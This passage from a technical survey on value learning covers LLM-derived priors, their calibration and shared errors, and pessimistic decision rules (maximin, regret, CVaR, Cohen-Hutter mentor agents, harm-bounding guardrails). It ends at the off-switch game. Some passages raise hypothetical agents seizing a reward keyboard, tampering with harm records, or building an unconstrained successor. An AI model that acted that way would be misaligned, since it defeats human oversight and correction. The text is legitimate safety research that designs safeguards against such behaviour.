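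Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, combined such proposals with Bayes' rule. In one example, a diner walks past an open Chinese restaurant to check on a Japanese one, finds it closed and goes back to the Chinese one. GPT-4o wrote twenty hypotheses about the diner's tastes and estimated how likely each move would be under each hypothesis. A separate calculation then applied Bayes' rule and assigned a probability of 48.4 percent to the hypothesis that the diner liked Japanese food best and Chinese food second. When GPT-4o had to estimate the final probabilities directly, it gave the same hypothesis 1.2 percent, less than the 5 percent it would get from an even split.

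*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives a more general reason to apply Bayes' rule outside the language model. It tested a range of language models without step-by-step reasoning and found that they did not update accurately on the evidence in their prompts. *GUIDE* (2026) likewise recommends using a language model as the interface to a Bayesian learner rather than as the model of someone's preferences. But Gelpí and colleagues also took their likelihoods from GPT-4o, so an error in its predictions of a diner's behavior would carry over into the posterior even if the calculation were correct.

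Proposing goals with little compute and then filtering them doesn't require a large language model. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) used this approach to explain how people guess what someone is spelling with lettered blocks. Ten or so blocks can spell hundreds of words, so an observer considers a few plausible ones and compares them using Bayes' rule.

Newer systems also revise their candidates. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) weights each hypothesis by how well it fits the data, replaces poor hypotheses with copies of good ones, and has a language model rewrite the copies so they differ. It keeps the weights fairly even at first so a little early evidence can't eliminate most of the pool. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), each hypothesis pairs an English description with a Python program, which makes its predictions definite.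 These systems share a problem with the program that invented u2 to explain past votes. If a model rewrites a hypothesis to fit the evidence, the good fit is weaker support for the hypothesis than it looks.

Even a perfect filter can't select a goal that nobody proposed. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* tested this with 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among twenty candidates, a language model found it every time by comparing them in pairs, but only 56 to 63 percent of the time when asked directly for the most likely candidate or for probabilities. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, every method, including pairwise comparison, succeeded only 27 to 37 percent of the time. For the wetland agent, generating u2 may therefore be harder than recognising it.

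A spread of candidates also helps an agent choose its questions. Handa and colleagues combined language models with Bayesian question selection in 2024, and *BED-LLM* (2025) uses a similar approach to learn which films people like. It selects questions by how much information it expects from the answers, which led to better recommendations than simply prompting the model to ask questions. But *BED-LLM* notes that language models may struggle to produce suitable uncertainty about something as abstract as taste. An agent that is too sure of the answer will expect to learn little by asking.

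### Reward functions written as code

A language model can also write a utility function as a program. In Eureka, a system from 2023, a model wrote reward programs and improved them using the true measure of success, which a value learner doesn't have. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Apple that needs only demonstrations.

The inputs are a set of states from expert demonstrations, a set of states from random behaviour, a population size P, a number of generations K, a number of rounds M and a budget for training agents. The output is one program that takes a state and returns a reward. The algorithm works as follows:

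1. Show a language model some of the expert's states and have it write several reward programs. It may also remove expert states that don't help solve the task.
2. Calculate the fitness of each program, which is high when the program rewards the expert's states and not the others.
3. Pick a program r with probability proportional to e^f(r), where f(r) is its fitness. Show the language model its code, some states it handles badly and the rewards it gave them, and have the model rewrite it. Do this P times, then keep the best P programs, old or new.
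4. Repeat step 3 for K generations.
5. Train an agent on the best program for a limited time, and add the states it visits to the non-expert set.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for M rounds, then return the program with the highest fitness.

The fitness is

$$f(r) = E_{\text{expert}}[\log D_r(s)] + E_{\text{other}}[\log(1 - D_r(s))], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy takes action a in state s. D_r(s) approaches 1 as the reward r(s) rises, so the first term favours high rewards for the expert's states and the second favours low rewards elsewhere.

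The prior enters in steps 1 and 3, because a language model is far more likely to write a program that rewards reaching a red ball than one that rewards standing on odd-numbered squares. It resembles a simplicity prior, but a program's probability depends on what programmers tend to write, not on length alone. Designers don't have to specify this prior numerically, but they can't easily inspect it.

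Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as opening a door of a given colour. They compared it with GAIL, an older method that trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and with an agent trained on the true reward. GRACE learned from 8 expert demonstrations per task, and GAIL from 2,000. The table shows some of the success rates.

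| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Pick up an object in a given place | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Open the matching door (new task) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Many tasks with one reward function | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

The researchers invented the matching-door task and two others so that the language model could not have seen them in public code. GRACE's low score on the matching-door task suggests that its prior is weaker on unfamiliar tasks, but the evidence is limited. On another new task, placing an object between two others, agents trained on GRACE's reward did as well as agents trained on the true reward, although both succeeded only 9 percent of the time.

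In walking simulations, GRACE scored 6,085 with a four-legged body, compared with 5,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations and 6,239 for the true reward. With a humanoid body, whose state contains many more numbers, GRACE scored 5,921 and GAIL 6,521. With only 8 to 12 demonstrations for each of three clock tasks on Android phones, GRACE learned to rate the expert's states above the others.

People can read the program, so someone might notice that a reward function for the wetland never mentions birds. But GRACE returns only the best program, without probabilities. If the demonstrations don't distinguish u1 from u2, programs for the two could have the same fitness, and an agent given only the program for u1 would behave as if p were 1. Designers could keep the final population, but they shouldn't use e^f(r) as the programs' probabilities. Fitness is an average over states, so these weights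 would not become more concentrated as evidence accumulated.

A program can also contain all the right quantities and still reward the wrong thing. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) used a program written by a language model as a prior and learned a correction from people's preferences. On one set of robot tasks, the program was the best of three priors. In simulated walking, it included forward speed, upright posture and height, but the way it combined them rewarded staying put. The correction first had to cancel part of the prior, which slowed learning.

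### A good average and a good spread

If the agent can wait, the spread of its prior matters as well as the average, and a language model may get only one of them right.

Suppose a language model estimates that draining the wetland is worth 4, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 6. Under a normal distribution with that interval, the agent is nearly certain that draining is good. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting one period to learn the true value is worth 3.6, so the agent drains at once. The interval would have to be more than four times as wide for the agent to wait.

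Many models need corrections of about that size. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics. The models' 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the model. The figure was 42.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 20 percent for GPT-5.2. If their errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, Claude's intervals should be about 3.5 times as wide and GPT-5.2's about 7.7 times. After that correction, an agent would still drain the wetland if the interval from 2 to 6 came from Claude Opus 4.5, but would wait if it came from GPT-5.2.

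Larger models generally did better, but more reasoning before answering didn't consistently help. Stronger models have since replaced these two, but in a November 2026 audit that included Claude Opus 4.7, Zou and Liu still found that stated intervals contained anywhere from 10 to 100 percent of the true values. Renda and colleagues also found only a weak relationship between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so an agent can't safely treat a narrow interval as a sign that the model's estimate is accurate.

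Arcanjo and colleagues had a similar problem. When they asked the language model for ranges, they had to widen them about 16-fold before learning was as fast as with their fixed spread. Replacing their spread with the one from the hierarchical model changed the accuracy of the first predictions by at most 2 percentage points, but it made later learning faster on six of the seven datasets. The spread matters from the start for an agent that can postpone an irreversible action, but these tests would not show that, because they scored predictions and did not include the option to wait.

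Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. They took a sample of questions with known answers, divided each error by the width of the stated interval, and found the multiple of the width that would have covered the true answer 95 percent of the time. Applying this multiple to new questions brought coverage close to 95 percent in most cases. But conformal prediction guarantees coverage only if the new questions resemble the old ones. Designers could calibrate a model on what other villages turned out to want, but this would help less with the first decision of its kind.

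Another approach uses data about the new case to set the prior's spread. In one of Zou and Liu's tests, this reduced the harm from a badly wrong average about fourfold. They also tried a mixture of the language model's prior and a vaguer one, weighted by how well each explained the data. Across 40 tests on outside datasets, the mixture's error was never more than 7.5 percent above the better option's. Both methods need some data first, so neither can help an agent that drains the wetland on its first day.

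### Names, places and unusual cases

*AutoElicit* (2024) builds a prior by asking a language model for it many times in different words. Zou and Liu found that errors from different paraphrases had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, so nearly all the paraphrases were wrong in the same way and didn't provide independent estimates.

Feature names matter much more. When Zou and Liu replaced them with labels such as "feature 1", the models gave averages at or near zero. When they kept the names but swapped the features' descriptions, the prior hardly changed on 17 of 28 problems. So a designer who labels the marsh "unimproved land" may get a different prior from one who labels it "wetland", even if both attach the same description. Where the names were meaningless, the model's prior reflected the wrong descriptions, and in the worst case it increased the prediction error by 53 percent.

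Zou and Liu gave a language model three problems with known formulas, such as the loss of pressure in a pipe, without showing it the formulas. The model got the sign of every relevant effect right and gave every irrelevant effect an average of exactly zero, but it got the sizes wrong. For the wetland, the signs are easy to predict because people generally like both large harvests and living marshes, but the decision to drain it depends on how much they like each.

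Arcanjo and colleagues tested a prior from Qwen, a language model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on data from car buyers in the United States and China who had answered the same survey. For the American buyers, it did better than a prior centred on zero on both accuracy and a measure that penalises confident mistakes. For the Chinese buyers, it was 7 percentage points more accurate than the zero-centred prior but did worse on the other measure, because it was too confident when it was wrong. A developer's home country therefore doesn't determine whose preferences its model represents well.

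Leaving out the buyers' personal details, such as age, income and city, improved the prior in both countries. For the Chinese buyers, it became better than the zero-centred prior on both measures. The model's generalisations about particular kinds of people may have hurt the prior more than they helped. On three of the other datasets, however, including personal details improved accuracy.

Zou and Liu warn that such priors can carry associations from historical discrimination, and that comparing a prior with new data won't reveal a bias that both share. If agricultural agencies have written more about drainage than fishing families have, both the model's training text and the district's records may favour drainage, and the agent would then treat the records as confirmation of its prior.

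Models also do worse on subjects that people seldom discuss. Hobor and colleagues compared the models' estimates with a fixed guess of 50 percent. The models were closer to the truth on 89 percent of questions about personality traits, but on only 61 percent of those from an American health survey. On the health questions, their median estimate was 18 percent, while the median true figure was 40 percent. In a preliminary test, letting models search the web made two of the more accurate ones less accurate. If a language model likewise falls back on a typical answer when it knows little about a district, it may miss that this particular district depends on its marsh.

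### Common sense and shared mistakes

Common sense in the prior might prevent most early harm. A language model has learned from so much human writing that it should rarely give a high probability to a goal most people would hate.

The results for ordinary choices are more modest. Compared with a prior centred on zero, the method that Arcanjo and colleagues tested made about half as many wrong first predictions on two travel datasets, where the zero-centred prior did worse than guessing. It made only about a tenth fewer for Chinese car buyers and for Americans deciding whether to buy an electric car. Zou and Liu tested 18 outside problems, selected by a fixed rule. The language model's average clearly helped on six, hurt on four, and made little difference on the other eight. Where it hurt, it increased the error by 9 to 57 percent.

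Neither test is quite fair to the claim, because survey designers often choose options that people find hard to decide between, while the worst things an agent could do, such as putting scorpions in people's bedrooms, are mostly easy to recognise. Common sense probably removes much of the harm from goals that almost everyone rejects. It helps less with the wetland, where people disagree and both sides have written plenty, and an agent that avoids obvious harms could still start at p = 0.99 there.

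A more serious objection is that the remaining mistakes are shared. Zou and Liu found error correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between repeated answers, and 0.89 to 0.99 between models from two companies. If each answer has an error variance of s² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of K answers has an error variance of

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{K}\right)$$

With ρ at 0.95, averaging twenty answers reduces the standard deviation of the error by only about 2 percent.

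An agent that treats these answers as independent can lose its reason to wait. Suppose a language model's estimate of the value of draining is 4, with a standard deviation of 6. Waiting was worthwhile when the same estimate came from other districts. If the agent asks the model twenty times, gets the same answer each time and treats the replies as independent evidence, the standard deviation falls to 1.3. Waiting is now worth 3.6, less than the 4 from draining immediately, so the agent drains. But it has learned almost nothing from the repeated answers, because with a correlation of 0.95 the standard deviation should only have fallen to 5.9.

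Part of the shared error arose because the models tended to report a feature's overall association with the outcome instead of its effect with everything else held fixed. For instance, a model might associate drainage with prosperity when drained districts prosper because they have better soil. On one housing dataset, removing this pattern lowered the correlations between models from at least 0.96 to between 0.09 and 0.78. But in a test with randomly chosen true effects, the correlations stayed at 0.96 or above, and neither better prompts nor algebra removed the shared error. All these measurements come from regression problems, and most used one small Gemini model. Errors about human values may be less correlated, but substantial correlation still seems likely because developers train their models on much of the same text.

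Shared errors matter most when many agents use the same prior. Suppose a thousand agents each manage one marsh and have a 10 percent chance of wrongly draining it. If their errors are independent, about a hundred marshes disappear. If they all rely on the same language model and therefore err together, there is a 10 percent chance that all thousand disappear. The expected loss is a hundred marshes in both cases, so an agent that cares only about the expected number would be indifferent. But the shared error is worse, because losing the last marsh where a species lives does more harm than losing the first.

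A shared mistake is also easier to correct, provided the agents don't all act at once. If one agent drained its marsh while the others waited to see how people in its district reacted, a wrong prior might lead to the loss of one marsh instead of a thousand. This works only if the districts are alike, people react quickly, and the designers make the other agents wait.

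## Acting on the worst plausible utility function

The wetland agent drains at p = 0.99 because it averages over its candidate utility functions, and u2 has too little probability to change the decision. Designers who can't find a better prior could give the agent a different decision rule. Under a pessimistic rule, the agent picks the action whose worst result across a set of plausible candidates is best.

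### Worst cases, regrets and tails

The simplest pessimistic rule is maximin. If S is the set of plausible utility functions and V_u(π) is the value of policy π according to u, the agent chooses the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{u \in S} V_u(\pi)$$

Draining the wetland scores −10 at worst and keeping it scores 0, so the agent keeps it. The value of p makes no difference as long as u2 is in the set.

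Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, consider maximin too conservative because it ignores what the agent gives up. They prefer minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested but did not endorse. Here the agent measures regret separately for each candidate u:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, u) = \max_{\pi'} V_u(\pi') - V_u(\pi)$$

The agent picks the policy whose largest regret over the set is smallest. Keeping the wetland has a regret of 10 if u1 is right, and draining it has a regret of 10 if u2 is right, so the two policies tie.

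Neither rule uses the candidates' probabilities, except perhaps to decide which ones belong in the set. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a measure from finance that does, conditional value at risk. It is the average over the worst fraction q of cases. For a policy whose value X depends on which candidate is right,

$$\text{CVaR}_q(X) = \max_{\sigma} \left( \sigma - \frac{1}{q} E[\max(0, \sigma - X)] \right)$$

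With q = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as q approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. The rules give different answers at p = 0.6 if the agent can also drain only the upper meadow, which scores 7 under u1 and −3 under u2:

| | Drain everything | Drain the upper meadow | Keep | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 3 | 0 | Meadow |
| Worst case | −10 | −3 | 0 | Keep |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 10 | 3 | 10 | Meadow |
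| Average of the worst half | −6 | −1 | 0 | Keep |

Minimax regret guarantees that, whichever candidate in the set is right, no other policy could have beaten draining the meadow by more than 3. If the meadow is not an option, an agent that averages over the worst fraction q drains the wetland when p is above 1 − q/2. With q at 5 percent, that threshold is 0.975.

The rules also differ in how hard they are to compute. Planners can often solve maximin problems one step at a time, but this doesn't work for minimax regret, because the imagined adversary must keep the same reward function throughout. Regan and Boutilier instead solve a series of optimisation problems, some of which are slow to solve. Earlier work had shown that computing minimax regret is intractable in general, and *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) proposes a faster method. Conditional value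 at risk is easier to compute, because linear programming can find the best policy for a finite sample of reward functions. Brown and his coauthors also let designers mix it with the ordinary average, since a self-driving car programmed only for the worst cases might never merge onto a busy highway.

Minimax regret can also help during training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), an adversary chose training levels on which the learner's regret was high. These tended to be levels where a proxy goal and the true goal required different behaviour. In a maze game with cheese in the corner, agents trained this way learned the true goal even when only 1 percent of the underlying levels distinguished the two goals. Agents trained on randomly sampled levels failed at proportions where this method succeeded. But calculating this regret requires the true goal, which a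 value learner does not have.

### The worst case depends on the zero point

Adding a constant to one of the utility functions can change a maximin agent's choice, but not the choice of an agent that averages. Suppose the designers subtract 20 from every score under u1. Draining then scores −10 under both candidates, while keeping scores −20 under u1 and 0 under u2. The maximin agent now drains because keeping has the lower worst score, although u1 and u2 still represent the same preferences as before.

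Regret removes this problem because the constant cancels out, but regret still depends on the units of each utility function. If the designers multiply u2 by ten, the largest regret is 100 for draining everything, 30 for draining the meadow and 10 for keeping the wetland, so the agent keeps the wetland. If they multiply u1 by ten instead, the largest regrets for draining everything and keeping the wetland swap, and the agent drains everything.

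*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) discusses the zero point for a robot that plans for the worst case. If designers give one option a value of zero under every candidate, the robot will always choose it unless some alternative is better under all of them. The original wetland table does this by scoring keeping the wetland at 0 in both columns. Setting the zero point there makes sense if leaving the land alone is safe, but it means the designers have decided in advance that it is.

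### Treating a stated goal as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues focused mainly on reward functions that leave something out. A designer usually writes a reward function with particular situations in mind and checks that it works there. The researchers propose that a robot treat the written function as evidence of what the designer wanted, in the setting where the designer tested it.

Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote, w the weights that the designer really has in mind, and M̃ the training environment. A path ξ through the environment has features φ(ξ), such as the distance travelled or the number of grass squares crossed. The likelihood is

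$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M}) \propto e^{\kappa\, E[w \cdot \phi(\xi)]}$$

where the expectation is over the paths that a robot following w̃ would take in M̃, and κ measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. A designer is therefore more likely to write w̃ if it produces behaviour in training that is good according to w. The robot combines this likelihood with a prior over w. The hard part of the calculation is the constant hidden by the ∝ sign, which depends on w and involves every reward function that the designer could have written instead.

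Suppose the training environment contains no lava. Then no path crosses lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for lava's weight is the same as the prior. The designer may have given lava a weight of 0, but the robot can't infer from this whether lava is harmless.

Likewise, if the wetland agent's designers tested the instruction "maximise grain" only on dry farms, the instruction is no evidence about whether they also care about marshes, even if they tested it carefully.

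Uncertainty about lava isn't enough to make the robot avoid it. Suppose the prior allows any weight on lava from −10 to +10, and a route across one square of lava scores 4 points better on travel than the route around it. The average weight is 0, so a robot that plans for the average expects to gain 4 points by crossing, and it crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. In this example, the lava route would then score about 6 points worse than the route around, so the robot would go around.

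"Inverse Reward Design" tested this in Lavaland, a small grid world where the true goal is to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. A robot that took the written reward literally could drive through the lava, while a robot that used inverse reward design reliably avoided it. In another version, two sensors agreed about every square in training, but one of them misread lava as the target in the test. The robot using inverse reward design headed for the real target, where both sensors agreed.

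In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The method still worked about as well when the written reward used these numbers directly. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and the written reward used those labels. The labels are not a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, yet the robot had to find weights on those numbers that matched behaviour planned from the labels, and also work out how uncertain those weights were.

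In a preliminary comparison, the robot did better when it took the worst weights separately for each step, because each sample then had to capture the worst case for only one kind of terrain. Of three possible zero points, the average features seen in training worked best, probably because the training and test maps were similar. The researchers expect the right choice to vary between situations.

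Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". The robot's choices also depend on the prior. If the prior had allowed lava weights only from −3 to +10, the route across the lava would have scored at least +1, and the robot would have taken it.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

An agent with a very large hypothesis class can't use maximin over all of it, because some hypothesis will predict disaster for any action. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, restrict the worst case to the most probable hypotheses and give the agent a mentor. Their hypotheses are world-models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and V is a discounted average of future rewards, so it lies in the same range. At each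 step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their total probability exceeds β, a number such as 0.95. Call this set M_β.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst case over the set, $\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \in M_\beta} V_{\nu}^{\pi}$, and records its worst-case value, Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates the value X that this mentor would achieve in this world.
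4. It draws a positive random number Z. If X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0, the mentor chooses the next action. Otherwise the agent follows π^β.

The agent therefore asks more often when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2 and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half of the time.

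Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be any event that a program can recognise from the agent's history within certain limits on time and memory. If the true world-model μ is in the hypothesis class, which must also contain every world-model within similar limits, then with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1 - \beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

the agent never causes E for the first time. Either the mentor takes the action that first causes E, or E never happens as a direct result of an action. Here w(μ) is the prior probability of μ, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. The designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it. They only need to know roughly how hard it would be to recognise.

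### Why the theorem holds

The proof uses a second world-model, μ_E, which makes the same predictions as μ until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. The constant c_E is w(μ_E)/w(μ), the ratio of the two models' prior probabilities, so the denominator in the theorem is w(μ_E).

Until E happens, μ and μ_E predict every observation equally well, so the ratio between their probabilities stays at c_E. Misleading evidence can lower the probability of μ, w(μ | h), where h is the history so far. But if μ is true, 1/w(μ | h) does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of k is at most 1/k, by the same argument that limited the growth of the odds in the voting example.

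As long as μ_E has a posterior probability above 1 − β, it is in the set M_β, because the set could not reach a total probability of β without it. An action that causes E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent follows another policy if one has a positive worst-case value and otherwise hands the decision to the mentor. The agent can fail only if the probability of μ_E falls from w(μ_E) to 1 − β or below, which has a probability of at most (1 − β)/w(μ_E).

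A similar threat kept AIXI following a bad policy under the dogmatic prior. In both cases, the agent can't observe any evidence against the threat while it obeys. Cohen and Hutter use this to stop the agent from trying new things on its own.

### How much pessimism is enough

Suppose μ_E has a prior probability of one in a million. To keep the chance of failure at or below 1 percent, the designers need (1 − β)/10⁻⁶ to be at most 0.01, so 1 − β must be at most 10⁻⁸ and β must be at least 0.99999999. If the prior probability were a thousand times smaller, 1 − β would have to be a thousand times smaller too.

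Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent starts work with a much higher probability on μ. This raises μ_E in proportion but can't raise c_E. If describing E takes 20 bits, a simplicity prior makes c_E roughly one in a million. Even an agent nearly certain of μ then needs 1 − β to be about 10⁻⁸ for the same guarantee.

For the wetland, the agent can apply the same rule to utility functions, with β at 0.95. At p = 0.94, u1 alone does not reach 0.95, so the agent must include u2, and it keeps the land. At p = 0.96, u1 is enough, so the worst case covers only u1 and the agent drains the land on its first day. The rule raises the threshold at which the prior becomes dangerous from 0.5 to 0.95, or from 0.91 to 0.95 if the agent would otherwise have waited for conclusive evidence.

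Even at p = 0.94, a single vote against restoration can end the protection by raising p to 0.97, above β = 0.95. This happens 40 percent of the time if u2 is right, which is within the bound of (1 − β)/w = 0.05/0.06, or 83 percent. The designers would need β = 0.9994 to lower the bound to 1 percent. The agent would then need about 14 votes on average before draining if u1 is right, which seems a small delay in exchange for protecting a marsh.

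Cutting off the set at a fixed probability also ignores how bad the excluded candidates are. If draining scored −1,000 under u2 instead of −10, an averaging agent at p = 0.96 would value it at −30.4 and keep the land. The pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 would still drain it, because u2 is not in the set. Averaging over the worst 5 percent of cases avoids this problem, and at p = 0.96 it gives draining a score of −6 even in the original table.

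### Paralysis and harm from inaction

With β high enough, the agent never causes a new event by itself, even if the event would be good. More experience doesn't change this, because μ_E makes the same predictions as μ until E happens. If the mentor has never drained a marsh, the agent may never drain one, whatever it learns about the district's need for farmland.

In the forum version of *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), Cohen admits that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. Rohin Shah commented that the same doubt applies to other methods for making an agent safe without knowing what people value. It may be impossible to rule out every catastrophe and still have a useful agent.

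Cohen and Hutter expect moderate pessimism to leave an agent more room to act. A 99 percent pessimistic agent could still use any pattern it was more than 99 percent confident in, and people probably miss many of these. Moderate pessimism might also prevent some serious failures. Suppose an agent receives its rewards through a keyboard. It might be rewarded for satisfying the operators, or it might be rewarded for certain keystrokes. Seizing the keyboard would be excellent under the keystroke hypothesis but terrible under the operator hypothesis, so a pessimistic agent that considers both would leave the keyboard alone.

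Pessimism can also do harm when leaving things alone is dangerous. Suppose a flood threatens the district and the agent could open a gate that nobody has opened before. It would either refuse to open the gate or wait for its mentor, and the houses might flood in the meantime.

A more pessimistic agent doesn't always interfere less. Suppose u1 has a probability of 0.5, u2 has 0.49, and a third candidate, which penalizes mosquito-borne disease, has 0.01. The third candidate assigns −12 to keeping the marsh and 0 to draining it. With β = 0.95, the set contains only u1 and u2, and the agent keeps the marsh. With β = 0.995, the set also contains the third candidate. The worst score is now −12 for keeping the marsh and −10 for draining it, so the agent drains it because of a candidate that is probably wrong. The set alone therefore does not protect the marsh, though the mentor might step in under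 Cohen and Hutter's full design.

According to Cohen and Hutter, Chris Gaskett found in 2003 that extreme pessimism did more harm than good in experiments. Their own agent needs too much computation to run except with very simple world-models. In *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), Cohen argues that pessimistic agents need more efficient ways to measure uncertainty. He developed a statistical method whose running time grows slightly faster than the amount of data, whereas the standard method's running time grows with the cube of the amount of data.

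### Bounding the probability of harm

Designers could use a pessimistic estimate to block individual actions instead of planning the agent's whole policy pessimistically. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. The average opinion may underestimate the danger if the correct member is in the minority. But if the most worried member thinks an action is safe, it is at least that safe in reality.

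A committee that includes every conceivable theory would reject everything, so its members must be plausible. Bengio and colleagues rank theories by posterior probability and keep a theory if it has at least a fraction α of the total probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Let i* be the correct theory, P(i*) its prior probability and I_α the set of theories kept. If α < δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step and for every action x:

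$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, i^*) \le \max_{i \in I_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid x, i)$$

This result does not require independent observations, so it applies to an agent whose actions affect what it sees. When observations are independent, the correct theory eventually dominates, and the designers don't need its prior probability to choose α. But they don't know how long that will take, so the version for independent observations doesn't guard against an agent draining a marsh on its first day. With dependent observations, if the correct theory has a prior probability of one in a million and the permitted failure rate is 1 percent, α must be below 10⁻⁸.

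Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a gambling machine with ten levers. The agent's goal was to earn high rewards, but the machine exploded if a reward passed a threshold. Each game lasted up to 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 games per setting. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected nearly every lever, so the agent rarely died but earned little. It rejected few levers as α approached 1, and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that used the average predicted probability of harm, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

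Even a guardrail that used the correct theory did badly when it allowed a 10 percent risk at each step. If every action carried that risk, the chance of dying within 25 steps would be 93 percent. An agent that faces many irreversible decisions therefore needs a much lower risk limit for each decision than for all of them combined.

The prior also affects whether the guardrail can prevent tampering with records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when someone records it. While the records are accurate, both make the same predictions, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set, so the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with the records if tampering is harm under the correct theory.

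### Large penalties and predictors without goals

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar result without a worst-case rule. Their agent maximises expected reward, but its prior allows for a large negative reward, −L, although real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If it assigns probability q to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, so with L = 999, a 0.2 percent chance of this disaster is enough to trigger the handover.

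If the shortest program that recognises an event E is K(E) bits long, the agent never causes E before a mentor does, provided that

$$L \ge 2^{K(E) + C}$$

where C is a constant that does not depend on E. The guarantee is simpler than Cohen and Hutter's because it has no failure probability and does not depend on how complex the environment is. But the designers still have to match L to the prior. A 20-bit event requires an L of at least a million times 2^C, and each further bit doubles it. The catch-all candidate for the wetland needed a similar penalty, a score below −990 to offset a probability of 1 percent.

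Golden Handcuffs has some of the same drawbacks. The agent is uncomputable, and it can't achieve anything new that its mentors could not achieve first. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

A guardrail is useful only if its predictions are honest. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior from a fixed set of data, without rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that conceals danger in a coordinated way. The guardrail withholds an output if the predicted log-odds of harm from releasing it exceed those from withholding it by more than a threshold. An output can therefore pass even when harm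 is likely, if withholding it would be about as dangerous.

The proof covers dangerous goals that arise in the predictor, but not errors caused by too little data or computing power. It also guarantees safety only relative to a posterior, which a bad prior can distort. Suppose the guardrail checks the wetland agent's plan, counts drainage as harmful if u2 is right, and gives keeping the marsh a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm. With a threshold of 3, the guardrail blocks draining if its predicted chance of harm is above about 0.2 percent. At p = 0.99 that chance is 1 percent, so the agent has to keep the marsh. At p = 0.9995 a predictor that matches the posterior gives 0.05 percent, so the agent may drain it.

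## Asking a human and deferring to the answer

The agent could also tell the people of the district what it plans to do and let them stop it. Deferring means letting their answer decide the matter, which is more than asking for their opinion. If the people knew what they wanted, an agent that always deferred would never wrongly drain the marsh, however bad its prior. But an agent that maximises expected utility defers only when it expects to gain by deferring, and whether it expects to gain depends on its prior.

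### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out when deferring pays. A robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to the person, who knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Switching off is worth 0. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

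$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\, U] - \max\{E[U], 0\}$$

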